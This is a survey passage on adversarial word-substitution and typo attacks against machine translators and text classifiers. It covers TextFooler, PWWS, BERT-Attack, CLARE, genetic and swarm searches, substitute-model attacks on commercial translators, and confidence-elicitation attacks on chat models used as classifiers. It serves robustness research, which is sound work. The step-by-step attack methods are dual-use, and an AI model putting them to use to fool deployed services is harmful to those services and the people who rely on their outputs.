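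Unlimited changes often leave a French sentence that no longer matches its English translation, so the model learns from mismatched pairs. Letter swaps mostly avoid this. Giving the original sentences equal weight in training removed nearly all of the drop in performance on clean text, but did not make the model trained on unlimited changes any more resistant to letter swaps.

### Attacks on newer translators

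Peters and Martins found that newer translators handle random typos much better than the systems of 2017. The evidence is more mixed for edits that an attacker finds by search.

Burnyshev, Kostenok and Zaytsev (2023), in *Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks*, attacked two transformer translators, Marian and mBART. For most attacks, the damage to the translation was roughly proportional to the damage to the source. They scored each attack by measuring how similar the sources were before and after it, then subtracting the same measure for the translations, so a higher score means a better attack. A gradient attack on tokens scored 0.13 on chrF at its best setting, while simple random edits, such as swapped letters, scored 0.25. On two measures that use neural networks to compare meaning, no attack scored above 0.06. The models resisted the gradient attacks,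 but the title overstates how well they resisted letter edits.

*TransFool* (Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard, 2023) reached a less reassuring conclusion about the same families of translators. Its white-box attack uses a language model to look for fluent substitutes, and counts as successful if the translation's BLEU score falls by more than half. On Marian's English-to-French translator, it succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 37% for Michel's nearest-neighbour attack and 27% for an adapted Seq2Sick. In one example, it replaced "Oregon" with "Quebec", which should change the translation, but the French also wrongly dropped the phrase "the most eager".

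Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. TransFool's average relative decrease for this translator was 0.57 in BLEU but only 0.23 in chrF. Adding the source similarity of 0.85, measured with the Universal Sentence Encoder, gives success scores of 1.42 and 1.08. Measurement is also a problem for attacks that try to force a chosen word into the translation. In *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that the usual tests largely overestimate the success of these attacks, although a new attack still worked under the test they proposed instead.

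Commercial translators don't reveal their gradients. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, got around this by training a substitute model. Their method collects a service's outputs for 50 texts, sorts the texts and outputs into three clusters, and trains a classifier to predict the cluster from the text. It then swaps synonyms to push a new text towards the most distant cluster, and sends the result to the real service. With five queries per text, not counting those used to train the substitute, the relative decrease in chrF was:

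| Service | English to French | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Alibaba | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Baidu | 0.45 | 0.60 |

A sentence encoder measured the similarity between the original and altered English at 0.86 to 0.88, but the translation test included no human ratings. The test's figures probably overstate the number of real translation errors, because a synonym in the source can lead to a correct translation that shares fewer characters with the reference. This effect may be stronger in Chinese, where many words have only one or two characters.

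Another approach lets the original meaning change and judges the translation against the altered text. Kalikman and colleagues did this because they wanted harder test sentences, not adversarial examples in the strict sense. Their search follows the gradient of a model that predicts how difficult a text is to translate, then changes more words to make the result fluent. It turned "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today" into "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today".

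The edits lowered an automatic quality score, averaged across five target languages, from 0.93 to 0.82. Current systems were also affected: the score fell by 0.11 for Google's Gemini-3-Flash and 0.09 for TranslateGemma, compared with 0.13 for the older NLLB. Simply asking a language model to replace two words with harder ones lowered the average to 0.86.

People noticed less of a difference in the translations than in the English. On a scale of 1 to 5, their average rating of the English texts' grammar fell from 4.0 to 2.4, while their average rating of NLLB's translations fell from 3.8 to 3.4, which is within the margin of error. One altered text said that certain methods "will not mince to people" with diabetes. NLLB's German translation said the methods are not helpful to them, and a human translator probably could not have done better.

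## TextFooler: swapping words until the classifier changes its answer

Swapping whole words is easier to justify against a classifier than against a translator, because only the text's correct class has to stay the same. But HotFlip had found successful word swaps for only 2% of film-review sentences, under strict limits on which words it could replace and how many.

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin et al., 2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with near-synonyms one at a time until the classifier's predicted class changes. It is a black-box attack that uses the target model's probabilities as well as its predicted classes.

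They wanted people to agree that the altered text kept its label and its meaning and sounded natural. A program can't ask people about every possible swap, so the attack uses a condition that it can compute:

$$F(X_{adv})\neq F(X)\quad\text{and}\quad \text{Sim}(X,X_{adv})\ge\epsilon$$

Here $F(X)$ is the class the model gives to the text $X$, Sim is an automatic similarity score, and $\epsilon$ is the lowest score allowed.

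### Ranking the words by deleting them

TextFooler first deletes each word in turn to see how much it matters to the classifier, much as TextBugger does. Let $Y$ be the correct class, $F_Y(X)$ the probability the model gives it, and $X_{\setminus i}$ the text without its $i$-th word. If the model still answers $Y$ after the deletion, the word's importance is the fall in probability:

$$I_i=F_Y(X)-F_Y(X_{\setminus i})$$

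If the deletion changes the answer to another class $Z$, the score also includes the rise in the probability of $Z$:

$$I_i=\bigl(F_Y(X)-F_Y(X_{\setminus i})\bigr)+\bigl(F_Z(X_{\setminus i})-F_Z(X)\bigr)$$

With only two classes, the extra term never changes the ranking. One class gains exactly the probability the other loses, so the term doubles the score of any deletion that changes the answer. Such a deletion already lowers the original class's probability more than any deletion that leaves the answer unchanged.

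The term can matter when there are three or more classes. Suppose a model gives the correct class a probability of 0.60 and two others 0.20 each. Deleting one word lowers the correct class to 0.38 but leaves it the most probable, so the word scores 0.60 − 0.38 = 0.22. Deleting a different word instead lowers the correct class to 0.42 and raises another class to 0.50. That word scores 0.18 + 0.30 = 0.48, so the attack tries to replace it first.

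After ranking the words, TextFooler removes all stop words from the list of words to replace. HotFlip's word swaps also left stop words alone. The stop-word list in TextAttack's version includes "not", "never" and "nobody" as well as "the" and "of", so the attack can't reverse a sentence's meaning by replacing its negation.

TextFooler ranks the words only once, even though one swap can change how much the remaining words matter. HotFlip computes a new gradient after each change.

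### Where the near-synonyms come from

The replacements come from counter-fitted embeddings, which Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues described in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (2016). They had dialogue systems in mind, where confusing "cheap" with "expensive" could send a user to the wrong restaurant. Their method starts from ready-made embeddings and adjusts them using lists of synonyms and antonyms. Let $d_{uw}$ be the original distance between the words $u$ and $w$ (1 minus their cosine similarity), and $d'_{uw}$ the distance after the adjustment. The method minimises

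$$\sum_{\text{antonyms}}\max(0,\,1-d'_{uw})\;+\;\sum_{\text{synonyms}}d'_{uw}\;+\;\sum_{\text{old neighbours}}\max(0,\,d'_{uw}-d_{uw})$$

The first sum pushes antonyms apart until their vectors are at right angles, and the second pulls synonyms together. The third penalises moving a word away from its original neighbours, which preserves most of what the embeddings had learned from ordinary text. The lists contained 12,802 pairs of antonyms and 31,828 pairs of synonyms, for a vocabulary of 76,427 words.

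In one set of ordinary embeddings, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" included "cheaper" and "inexpensive". Counter-fitting removed these opposites, and the five nearest became "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". However, "overpriced" adds a criticism and "afford" is a verb. The new neighbours of "British" included "London" and "BBC", which are related to it but can't replace it. In the vectors that TextFooler uses, "dinner" and "breakfast" were still closer together than human similarity ratings would put them.

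### Choosing a replacement

Starting with the most important word, TextFooler goes through these steps:

1. Take up to 50 of the word's nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings, leaving out any below a minimum similarity.
2. Keep those with the same part of speech as the original word.
3. Put each one into the text and discard it if the Universal Sentence Encoder gives the new text too low a similarity score.
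4. See how the target model classifies the remaining versions. If any of them change the class, return the one most similar to the original text and stop.
5. Otherwise, keep the replacement that lowers the probability of the correct class most, provided that it does lower it, and move on to the next word.

The attack fails if it runs out of words to replace. In the published algorithm, step 3 compares each new version with the previous one, not with the original, so small shifts in meaning can add up.

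As an example, take the sentence "The plot is thin but the cast is wonderful", which a classifier rates as positive with a probability of 0.90. All of the numbers and candidates in this example are invented. Leaving out "the" and "is", which are stop words, the deletions give:

| Deleted word | Probability of "positive" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 0.30 (answer changes) | 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20 |
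| but | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| cast | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| plot | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| thin | 0.95 | −0.05 |

TextFooler starts with "wonderful". Its neighbours include "wonderfully", which fails the part-of-speech check, and "magical", which fails the similarity check. "Marvellous" lowers the probability to 0.81 and "wondrous" to 0.58. Neither changes the classifier's answer, so the attack keeps "wondrous", which lowers the probability more.

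The next word in the ranking is "but", a stop word, so the attack moves on to "cast". With "wondrous" already in place, "ensemble" lowers the probability to 0.35 and "troupe" lowers it to 0.46. Both change the answer to negative. "Ensemble" lowers the probability more, but TextFooler returns "The plot is thin but the troupe is wondrous" because that version has the higher similarity score.

Jin and colleagues' best-known real example is a negative review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and an LSTM labelled the result positive. A reader would still call it negative, because the characters are estranged from reality, but the swap removed some of the criticism. A commenter on Schneier on Security's *Fooling NLP Systems Through Word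 Swapping* (2020) objected that "contrived" and "engineered" don't mean the same thing and that most native readers would pause at the new phrase.

### How far accuracy fell

Jin and colleagues attacked three classifiers: WordCNN (a convolutional network that reads words), WordLSTM and BERT. They trained each one on MR, IMDB, Yelp, AG News and a collection of real and fake news articles. They also attacked BERT and two older models, InferSent and ESIM, on entailment, the task of judging whether a second sentence follows from a first. For this they used SNLI and MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied kinds of text. In TextAttack's version, the attack edits only the second sentence.

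They ran each attack on 1,000 randomly chosen test texts. The results for BERT were as follows (the MultiNLI row is for texts of the same kinds as the training data):

| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
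| AG News | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| SNLI | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |
| MultiNLI | 11 | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% | 78 |

TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on MR from 86.0% to 11.5%, an attack success rate of about 87%. The final accuracy is lower than a coin toss would give because TextFooler searches for versions of the reviews that BERT gets wrong, so the 11.5% doesn't measure how well BERT judges reviews in general.

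TextFooler changed a smaller percentage of the words in long texts but more words overall, roughly 3 in a single-sentence review, 13 in an IMDB review and 100 in a news article from the fake-news collection. After-attack accuracy was also highest on that collection, because the attack could easily make a classifier call a real article fake but had much more trouble making it call a fake article real.

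BERT was more robust than the older classifiers. On IMDB, WordLSTM's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 0.3% with 5.1% of the words changed, and WordCNN's fell from 89.2% to zero with 3.5% changed. On MR, both models' accuracy fell to about 3%.

Summaries of these results have often overstated the attack's success. The introduction to *Is BERT Really Robust?* reports that the attack reduced almost all the models to below 10% accuracy by changing less than 20% of the words, and *Breaking BERT* (2025) repeats these figures. But BERT's accuracy fell below 10% on only one of the five classification datasets, Yelp. MIT News' *Hey Alexa! Sorry I fooled you* correctly puts accuracy under 20%, but says the attack changed only 10% of the words, which was enough against BERT only on IMDB.

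The number of queries grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text. Against BERT, TextFooler needed about five to eight queries per word. It uses one of these to rank the word and most of the rest to test replacements. A researcher with a copy of the model can easily run this many queries, but someone attacking a commercial service would have to submit more than a thousand variations of one film review without the provider reacting.

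Jin and colleagues also compared TextFooler with published results for earlier attacks. Against an LSTM on IMDB, TextFooler succeeded 99.7% of the time and changed 5.1% of the words, while TextBugger succeeded 86.7% of the time and changed 6.9%. A 2018 attack by Alzantot and colleagues, which evolves a population of altered texts, succeeded 97.0% of the time but changed 14.7%. *TextFool*, an earlier draft of the paper, called the comparison indirect because the trained networks were not the same.

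### Which parts of the attack matter

To test the ranking, Jin and colleagues replaced it with a random choice of words and left everything else alone, including the share of words changed. BERT's accuracy was then:

| | MR | AG News | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.0% | 94.2% | 89.4% |
| Synonyms for random words | 68.3% | 80.8% | 59.2% |
| Synonyms for the highest-ranked words | 11.5% | 12.5% | 4.0% |

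Most of the fall in accuracy depends on choosing the right words to replace. On MR, swapping random words lowered accuracy about a quarter as much as swapping the words TextFooler selects. Random swaps lowered accuracy most on SNLI, possibly because few words in an eight-word sentence are unimportant.

The similarity check had a much smaller effect. When Jin and colleagues removed it, BERT's accuracy under attack fell from 11.5% to 6.2% on MR, from 13.6% to 11.2% on IMDB and from 4.0% to 3.6% on SNLI. The attack also needed fewer queries, 131 instead of 166 on MR. So the check blocks only a few swaps that would have worked, and almost none on SNLI. Jin and colleagues explain that the sentence encoder is less sensitive to changes of meaning in texts of under 20 words.

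The TextFooler paper's evidence that its similarity check protects meaning is partly circular. Removing the check lowered the average similarity between original and altered texts from 0.65 to 0.58 on MR, but the same encoder performs the check and produces the similarity score. The share of words changed also accounted for 94% of the variation in similarity for classification and 97% for entailment. The paper takes this to mean that the share of words changed and the similarity score are both useful measures of how much a text has changed. It could equally mean that the score measures little more than the share of words changed.

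One review described a film as "like a south of the border melrose place". Without the check, the attack replaced "place" with "mise", which makes no sense. With the check, it chose "spot", which is a reasonable synonym but loses the reference to the television series *Melrose Place*. In another review, the check stopped the attack from changing "expressive" faces to "diction" faces, but allowed "affective" faces.

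### Trying the altered texts on other models

An attacker who can't query the real target thousands of times might prepare texts against a different model and hope that they work on both. Jin and colleagues collected texts that had fooled one model and gave them to the other two:

| Task | Texts made to fool | Accuracy of the other models |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | WordCNN | WordLSTM 84.9%, BERT 90.2% |
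| IMDB | WordLSTM | WordCNN 74.9%, BERT 87.9% |
| IMDB | BERT | WordCNN 84.1%, WordLSTM 85.1% |
| SNLI | InferSent | ESIM 62.7%, BERT 67.7% |
| SNLI | ESIM | InferSent 49.4%, BERT 59.3% |
| SNLI | BERT | InferSent 58.2%, ESIM 54.6% |

The TextFooler paper calls the transfer of adversarial examples between models moderate, which is fair for SNLI. There was little transfer on IMDB, where BERT correctly classified 90.2% of the reviews altered to fool WordCNN, almost the same as its 90.9% on unaltered reviews. TextFooler's swaps exploit the words that one trained model relies on, and another model often relies on different ones.

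Jin and colleagues also write that texts made to fool BERT transfer best, but the figures don't support this. WordCNN did worse on texts made for WordLSTM than on those made for BERT, and InferSent did worse on texts made for ESIM than on those made for BERT.

The stronger transfer on SNLI may be an artifact of swaps that change the correct answer. If a swap does this, every competent model will give the new answer, and the test will count each of them as fooled.

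### Three kinds of bad replacement

Jin and colleagues describe three ways the swaps go wrong. The first arises because a word with several senses has only one vector in the embeddings, so its neighbours include synonyms for all of those senses. "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other". "Testify" is close to "show" in the sense of giving evidence, but here "shows" means displaying an object.

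The second problem is grammatical errors. "A man with headphones is biking" became "A man with headphones is motorcycle". A part-of-speech check can miss this because "biking" can be a noun as well as a verb, and TextAttack's version deliberately lets nouns and verbs replace each other. The check also doesn't test whether a replacement with the same part of speech fits the sentence. In an example from the earlier draft, "A boy is sitting still" became "A boy is sitting anymore".

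In the third kind, the new sentence is fluent but the correct answer has changed. Suppose the first sentence is "a kid with red hat is running" and the second is "a kid is running", which follows from it. If the attack changes the second to "a girl is running", it no longer follows, since the kid could be a boy. A model that now answers "neutral" is right, yet TextFooler counts the attack as a success. The same swap would rarely change whether a film review is positive, so a rule for acceptable synonyms that works for sentiment can be too loose for entailment.

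Other swaps on SNLI expose real mistakes. One picture caption described a child with wet hair holding a beach ball. BERT correctly labeled "The child is at the beach" as possibly but not necessarily true. When TextFooler changed the sentence to "The youngster is at the shore", BERT labeled it as following from the caption.

The examples don't show how common each kind of error is. Jin and colleagues had people rate 200 of the altered texts, and the raters mostly found them close in meaning to the originals.

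### Why it became the standard baseline

Jin and colleagues described TextFooler as a simple baseline, and almost every part of it already existed. They released their code, trained models and test texts, which made TextFooler easy to reuse and let others run new attacks on the same targets. Earlier teams had mostly trained their own models and picked their own test samples, which made success rates hard to compare.

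TextAttack then reduced the whole attack to a single command. Morris and colleagues ran it on BERT models of their own and got success rates close to the published ones on MR (88.7%, against 86.7%) and SNLI (96.3%, against 95.5%). On AG News, their rate was lower, at 79.5% instead of 86.7%. On IMDB it was 100% instead of 85.0%, though they tried only 100 reviews. Two copies of BERT trained on the same task can evidently differ quite a lot in how easily they give way. (The reconstruction also turned up a discrepancy between the similarity thresholds in the paper and those in the released code.)

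TextFooler is also a demanding test. Morris and colleagues ran several attacks on the same small LSTM, which classified 77.3% of film-review sentences correctly. Its accuracy fell to 64.6% under HotFlip's word swaps, 23.5% under DeepWordBug and 2.2% under TextFooler, though the three attacks work under different constraints.

Researchers have compared later attacks with TextFooler. *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks* (2020) reports that its attack left models with accuracy 15% lower on average than TextFooler did, while changing 14% fewer words. *destroR* (2025), a study of attacks on Bangla text, lists TextFooler among the standard baselines. *ZeroGAR* (2026), which tests models that classify texts linked in a network, uses TextFooler as its main word-swapping attack. Di Jin told MIT News that researchers have to examine attacks before they can build safe defences.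 However, retraining BERT on TextFooler's output made it only slightly harder to fool.

TextFooler needs the probability of each class, but Formento, Foo and Ng point out in *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) that commercial language models often return only the generated answer. Without probabilities, deleting a word usually produces no visible change, so TextFooler has no basis for ranking the words.

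They get around this by asking the model how confident it is. The prompt requests several guesses at the class and a confidence for each, from "lowest" to "highest", which the attack combines into an estimated probability. The attack chooses up to five words at random, tries counter-fitted synonyms for each, and keeps a swap if the stated confidence falls. On two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, it succeeded more often and needed fewer queries than the best earlier attack that used only the predicted class.

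## Other ways to pick replacement words and search among them

TextFooler takes its replacement words from counter-fitted embeddings and swaps one word at a time, in an order set at the start. Other attacks change one or both of these choices. The source of the replacement words determines which altered texts an attack can produce, and how many of the damaging ones it finds depends on the search.

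### Neighbours, synonyms and sememes

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) used counter-fitted embeddings a year before TextFooler. Its attack takes a word's eight nearest neighbours within a fixed distance. A language model ranks these by how well they fit the surrounding words, and the attack keeps the best four.

The PWWS attack, introduced in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019), takes candidates from WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense. Two synonyms in WordNet share at least one sense, but it may not be the sense used in the sentence. In a review that called a film "funny as hell", PWWS changed "funny" to "laughable", which can mean amusing but is more often an insult. An LSTM's prediction went from positive with 97% confidence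 to negative with 75%.

WordNet offers no synonyms for many names, so PWWS also replaces names of people, places and organisations with others of the same type. It picks the most common name that never occurs in texts of the correct class, so it tends to pick names typical of the wrong class. Changing the country in a news item changes the event it reports, though Ren and colleagues call such replacements a slight change in meaning.

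Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, used HowNet, which labels over 100,000 English and Chinese words using a set of about 2,000 sememes, or basic units of meaning. One word can replace another if they have the same part of speech and each has a sense labeled with the same sememes. This gave an average of 11 to 14 candidates per word, while WordNet and Alzantot's method each gave three or four. A sentence with eight replaceable words has about 65,000 versions if each word has three candidates, and about 430 million if each has eleven.

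For "pie" in "She breaks the pie dish", WordNet had no synonym, and Alzantot's method gave "tart" and "cake" but also "shoemaker". HowNet gave more than 60 words, including "cheese", "popcorn" and "ham". Zang and colleagues regard many of these as appropriate. These words fit the sentence and preserve its sentiment, but replacing "pie" with "popcorn" changes its meaning. Words with matching sememes may have only a category in common, such as food.

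### Words that fit the sentence

BERT learned language by predicting hidden words, which makes it another source of candidates. In *BAE* (2020), Garg and Ramakrishnan hide the word they want to replace and take BERT's 50 most probable guesses. These usually suit the grammar and the topic, but BERT ranks each guess $z$ by

$$p(z \mid \text{all the other words in the text})$$

and the original word does not appear in this expression. In "the food was good", BERT may well suggest "bad" for "good", because people write both sentences. BAE therefore discards guesses with a different part of speech, as well as any that bring the USE similarity between the old and new texts below 0.8. Only the similarity check can catch "bad", which is an adjective like "good".

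Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, leave the word visible and use BERT's predictions for its position. If the attack hid "cat" in "I like the cat", BERT could just as easily predict "dog". Leaving the word visible keeps the predictions closer to the original, and a single run of BERT supplies candidates for every word. BERT still doesn't distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so for sentiment tasks the attack removes known antonyms using a dictionary. Li, Ma and colleagues concede that some of the remaining candidates are antonyms or irrelevant words.

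*A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks* gives BERT the original sentence followed by a copy with the word to be replaced hidden, so the prediction can draw on both the word and its context. This attack changed "a portrait of grace in this world" to "a sketch of beauty in this world", while TextFooler changed it to "a spitting of grace in this universe".

The sources differ in what ties a candidate to the original word:

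| Source | Link to the original word | A poor candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted embeddings | Nearby vectors | "shoemaker" for "pie" |
| WordNet | One shared sense | "laughable" for "funny" |
| HowNet | The same sememes for one sense | "popcorn" for "pie" |
| BERT, word hidden | None before the similarity check | "bad" for "good" |
| BERT, word visible | The word influences the prediction | "inordinately" for "highly" in "I highly recommend it" |

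### Adding and merging words

BAE can also insert a word next to an important one, and these insertions account for much of its strength against BERT. On film-review sentences, TextFooler lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy from 85.3% to 30.7%. BAE lowered it to 44.1% by replacing words alone and to 19.2% by both replacing and inserting words.

CLARE, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) describe in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, can replace a word, insert one, or merge two into one. For each possible change it fills a gap with a word from the candidate set

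$$\{z : p(z \mid \text{context}) > k \ \text{ and }\ \text{sim}(x, x_z) > \ell\}$$

where $x_z$ is the text with $z$ in the gap, and $k$ and $\ell$ are thresholds for fluency and USE similarity. It picks the candidate that most lowers the probability of the correct class, keeps the best of the three kinds of change at each position, and applies the strongest changes first.

Li, Zhang and colleagues attacked BERT on AG News and also tested CLARE without each threshold. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model, averages 62.8 for the original items.

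| Attack | Success rate | Words changed | Perplexity | USE similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 56.1% | 23.3% | 331.3 | 0.69 |
| BERT-Attack | 63.4% | 7.9% | 90.6 | 0.71 |
| CLARE | 79.1% | 6.1% | 86.0 | 0.76 |
| CLARE, no similarity threshold | 82.4% | 6.9% | 86.8 | 0.70 |
| CLARE, no fluency threshold | 95.7% | 6.8% | 162.8 | 0.61 |

CLARE beat both other attacks on every measure in the table. Dropping a constraint raised its success rate every time, by more than 16 points in one case, although the search stayed the same.

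Fluent text can hide a change of meaning. In one passage, a woman says a magic word "but nothing happened". CLARE changed this to "but nothing unexpected happened", which reads well but means the spell could have worked. TextFooler's version of the same passage had her "flapping her pinkies", which a reader would notice at once.

The evidence that BERT is especially good at attacking itself is weak, despite the name BERT-Attack. When CLARE took its words from BERT instead of a compressed version of RoBERTa, a related model, it had to change 8.3% of the words instead of 6.1% for about the same success rate. BERT-Attack did improve on TextFooler against a BERT classifier on IMDB, reducing accuracy to 11.4% instead of 13.6% and using 454 queries per review instead of 1,134. It was less effective than TextFooler on the short second sentences of SNLI, reducing accuracy to 7.4% instead of 4.0%,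 perhaps because eight words provide little context.

### Evolving a population of texts

TextFooler works on a single text and never undoes a swap. Alzantot and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which keeps many altered texts at once and combines them:

1. Make 60 copies of the text and swap one randomly chosen word in each, using whichever candidate most raises the probability of the wrong class. This is mutation, and the 60 copies are the population.
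2. Give each copy a fitness, which is the probability the classifier assigns to the wrong class. If the classifier now chooses the wrong class for the fittest copy, stop.
3. Otherwise keep the fittest copy and produce 59 new ones. Each has two parents, which the algorithm draws at random with a probability proportional to their fitness. At every position, the new copy takes its word from one parent or the other with equal chance. This is crossover.
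4. Mutate each new copy once more and go back to step 2, for up to 20 generations.

Suppose the original sentence is "The plot is thin but the cast is wonderful". One parent replaces "cast" with "troupe", and the other replaces "wonderful" with "wondrous". Before mutation, their offspring has a 25% chance of having both swaps, a 50% chance of having only one, and a 25% chance of having neither. Crossover can therefore combine useful swaps that arose separately, but it can also discard them.

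The attack could change at most 20% of the words in an IMDB film review and 25% of those in an SNLI sentence. It succeeded on 97% of the reviews, with 14.7% of the words changed, and on 70% of the SNLI pairs, with 23% changed. The altered SNLI sentences averaged nine words, so the limit usually allowed only two swaps. An SNLI attack also counted as a success only if it turned "implies" into "contradicts" or the reverse. In one case, it did so by changing "runner" to "racer".

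A simpler version that made the same swaps without a population succeeded on only 52% of the IMDB reviews. This comparison overstates the genetic algorithm's advantage, because the simpler version picked the words to replace at random instead of ranking them by importance as TextFooler does.

### Better rankings and particle swarms

PWWS is greedy, like TextFooler, but takes more care over the order. It first finds the best substitute for every word and then scores word $i$ by

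$$H_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}\,\Delta P_i$$

where $S_i$ is the fall in the correct class's probability when an "unknown word" token replaces the word, and $\Delta P_i$ is the fall when the best substitute does. Take an invented case where hiding one word lowers the probability by 0.30 but its best synonym lowers it by only 0.05. For a second word, the falls are 0.10 and 0.25. A ranking by importance alone would start with the first word. PWWS starts with the second, whose score is about four times as high. Two values of $S$ can never differ by more than 1, so the first factor can favour one word over another by at most $e$, or about 2.7. The order therefore depends mainly on how well the substitutes work.

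Ren and colleagues compared PWWS with ranking by $S_i$ alone, using WordNet synonyms for both. Against a convolutional network on IMDB, PWWS lowered accuracy to 5.5% and changed 3.8% of the words, while ranking by $S_i$ alone lowered accuracy to 9.6% and changed 14.4% of the words. The gain was smaller against an LSTM, where PWWS changed 3.4% of the words instead of 4.7%.

Zang and colleagues used particle swarm optimisation, a method modelled on flocking birds. It also starts with 60 altered texts and runs for up to 20 rounds, but each text has a memory of the best version it has reached, and the swarm records the best version overall. In every round, a text may copy some words from its own best version and then some from the swarm's. The chance of the first move falls from 80% to 20% over the run while the chance of the second rises from 20% to 80%, so the texts explore separately at first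 and converge later. A random swap then follows with probability

$$\max\left(0,\ 1-2\times\frac{\text{words changed}}{\text{words in the text}}\right)$$

which is 80% for a text with a tenth of its words changed and zero once half have changed.

With WordNet candidates, the swarm search fooled BERT on 80.9% of SST-2 sentences, the genetic algorithm on 78.4% and PWWS's greedy search on 64.6%. Using sememe candidates instead raised the swarm search's rate to 91.2%.

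### Comparing the searches on equal terms

Jin and colleagues had reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than for the genetic attack, but the two attacks followed different rules. TextFooler accepted replacements with a cosine similarity to the original word as low as 0.5, while the genetic attack required 0.75. Morris and colleagues ran both searches under the same constraints, against BERT on film-review sentences:

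| Constraints | Search | Success rate | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | TextFooler's greedy search | 91.1% | 77 |
| TextFooler's | Genetic | 95.0% | 3,226 |
| Much stricter | TextFooler's greedy search | 10.6% | 27 |
| Much stricter | Genetic | 12.0% | 4,432 |

The genetic search succeeded more often in both cases, but under TextFooler's constraints it needed over 40 times as many queries. TextFooler's reported lead therefore came from looser constraints, not a better search. Switching to the genetic search raised the success rate by at most 4 points, while tightening the constraints lowered it by about 80 points.

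Such comparisons were difficult while every attack had its own code. The TextAttack library made them practical. TextAttack's version of PWWS, for example, combines a WordNet swap, a greedy search, the goal of any wrong class, and two rules that protect stop words and prevent a second change to the same word. A researcher can replace the WordNet swap with a HowNet one and leave the rest alone. (The library's version has no component for swapping names, so it isn't an exact copy of the original attack.)

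Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) used the library for a broader comparison in *Searching for a Search Method*. They also corrected a flaw in the population searches. Combining two texts that each satisfy the constraints can produce one that doesn't, and the original programs did not check for this. The table gives success rates against BERT on film-review sentences, with the average number of queries in brackets.

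| Search | Counter-fitted | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 17.6% (12) | 53.4% (24) | 48.8% (49) |
| TextFooler's ranking | 17.0% (29) | 54.0% (40) | 53.6% (59) |
| PWWS's ranking | 21.0% (41) | 58.2% (71) | 73.6% (205) |
| Greedy, all words at every step | 20.6% (35) | 59.4% (69) | 78.6% (214) |
| Beam search, width 8 | 21.8% (175) | 65.8% (303) | 81.2% (632) |
| Genetic | 21.8% (516) | 65.6% (1,063) | 80.0% (1,670) |
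| Particle swarm | 21.8% (2,413) | 65.4% (2,078) | 82.4% (2,039) |

The choice of candidates mattered more than the choice of search, partly because the counter-fitted words had to pass a strict similarity threshold of 0.9 that did not apply to the other two sources. When few candidates are left, even an elaborate search has few substitutions to try.

Random order did about as well as TextFooler's ranking in the first two columns, although Jin and colleagues had found that choosing words at random was far less effective. In Jin's test, the attack changed the same share of words whether it ranked them or chose them at random. Yoo's searches could continue until they had tried every word, so a poor order mattered less.

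The number of queries a search needs depends on the length of the text. For $W$ words with up to $T$ candidates each, a search that ranks the words once needs on the order of $W \times T$ queries, while a greedy search that reconsiders every word after each swap needs up to $W^2 \times T$. On the much longer Yelp reviews, with HowNet candidates, particle swarm search fooled BERT 96.6% of the time with about 62,000 queries per review, while TextFooler's ranking fooled it 91.9% of the time with 364. Yoo and colleagues recommend ranking the words once for long texts, and beam search or particle swarm search otherwise. The genetic algorithm had a higher success rate than beam search in only one of their 15 comparisons.

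### Word swaps and newer models

*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, June 2026) introduced GAversary, a genetic attack that looks for replacements whose vectors suit the four words on either side of the word being replaced. On film-review sentences, it lowered BERT's accuracy from 84.2% to 19.5%, compared with 36.5% for BAE and 59.8% for A2T, a faster attack that ranks words by gradient.

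The comparison has the same weakness that Morris and colleagues identified in 2020. Unlike BAE, GAversary has no constraint on part of speech or similarity. It also changed 20.7% of the words, compared with BAE's 13.7%, and used about twice as many queries. Although GAversary uses context, it still confused word senses, changing "figures from the real-life story", where "figures" means people, to "numerals from the real-life story".

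Singh and colleagues attacked a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT, so their results don't indicate how well current language models would withstand the attack. Formento and colleagues came closer to present practice by attacking Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They showed that synonym swaps can still fool chat models used as classifiers, but both models are small and several generations old.

Population searches work poorly on models that return only an answer. Without probabilities, every text in the population has the same fitness until one succeeds, so there is no basis for selection. Asking the model for its confidence, as Formento and colleagues did, would provide a rough ranking, but thousands of queries per sentence would be expensive with a large model.

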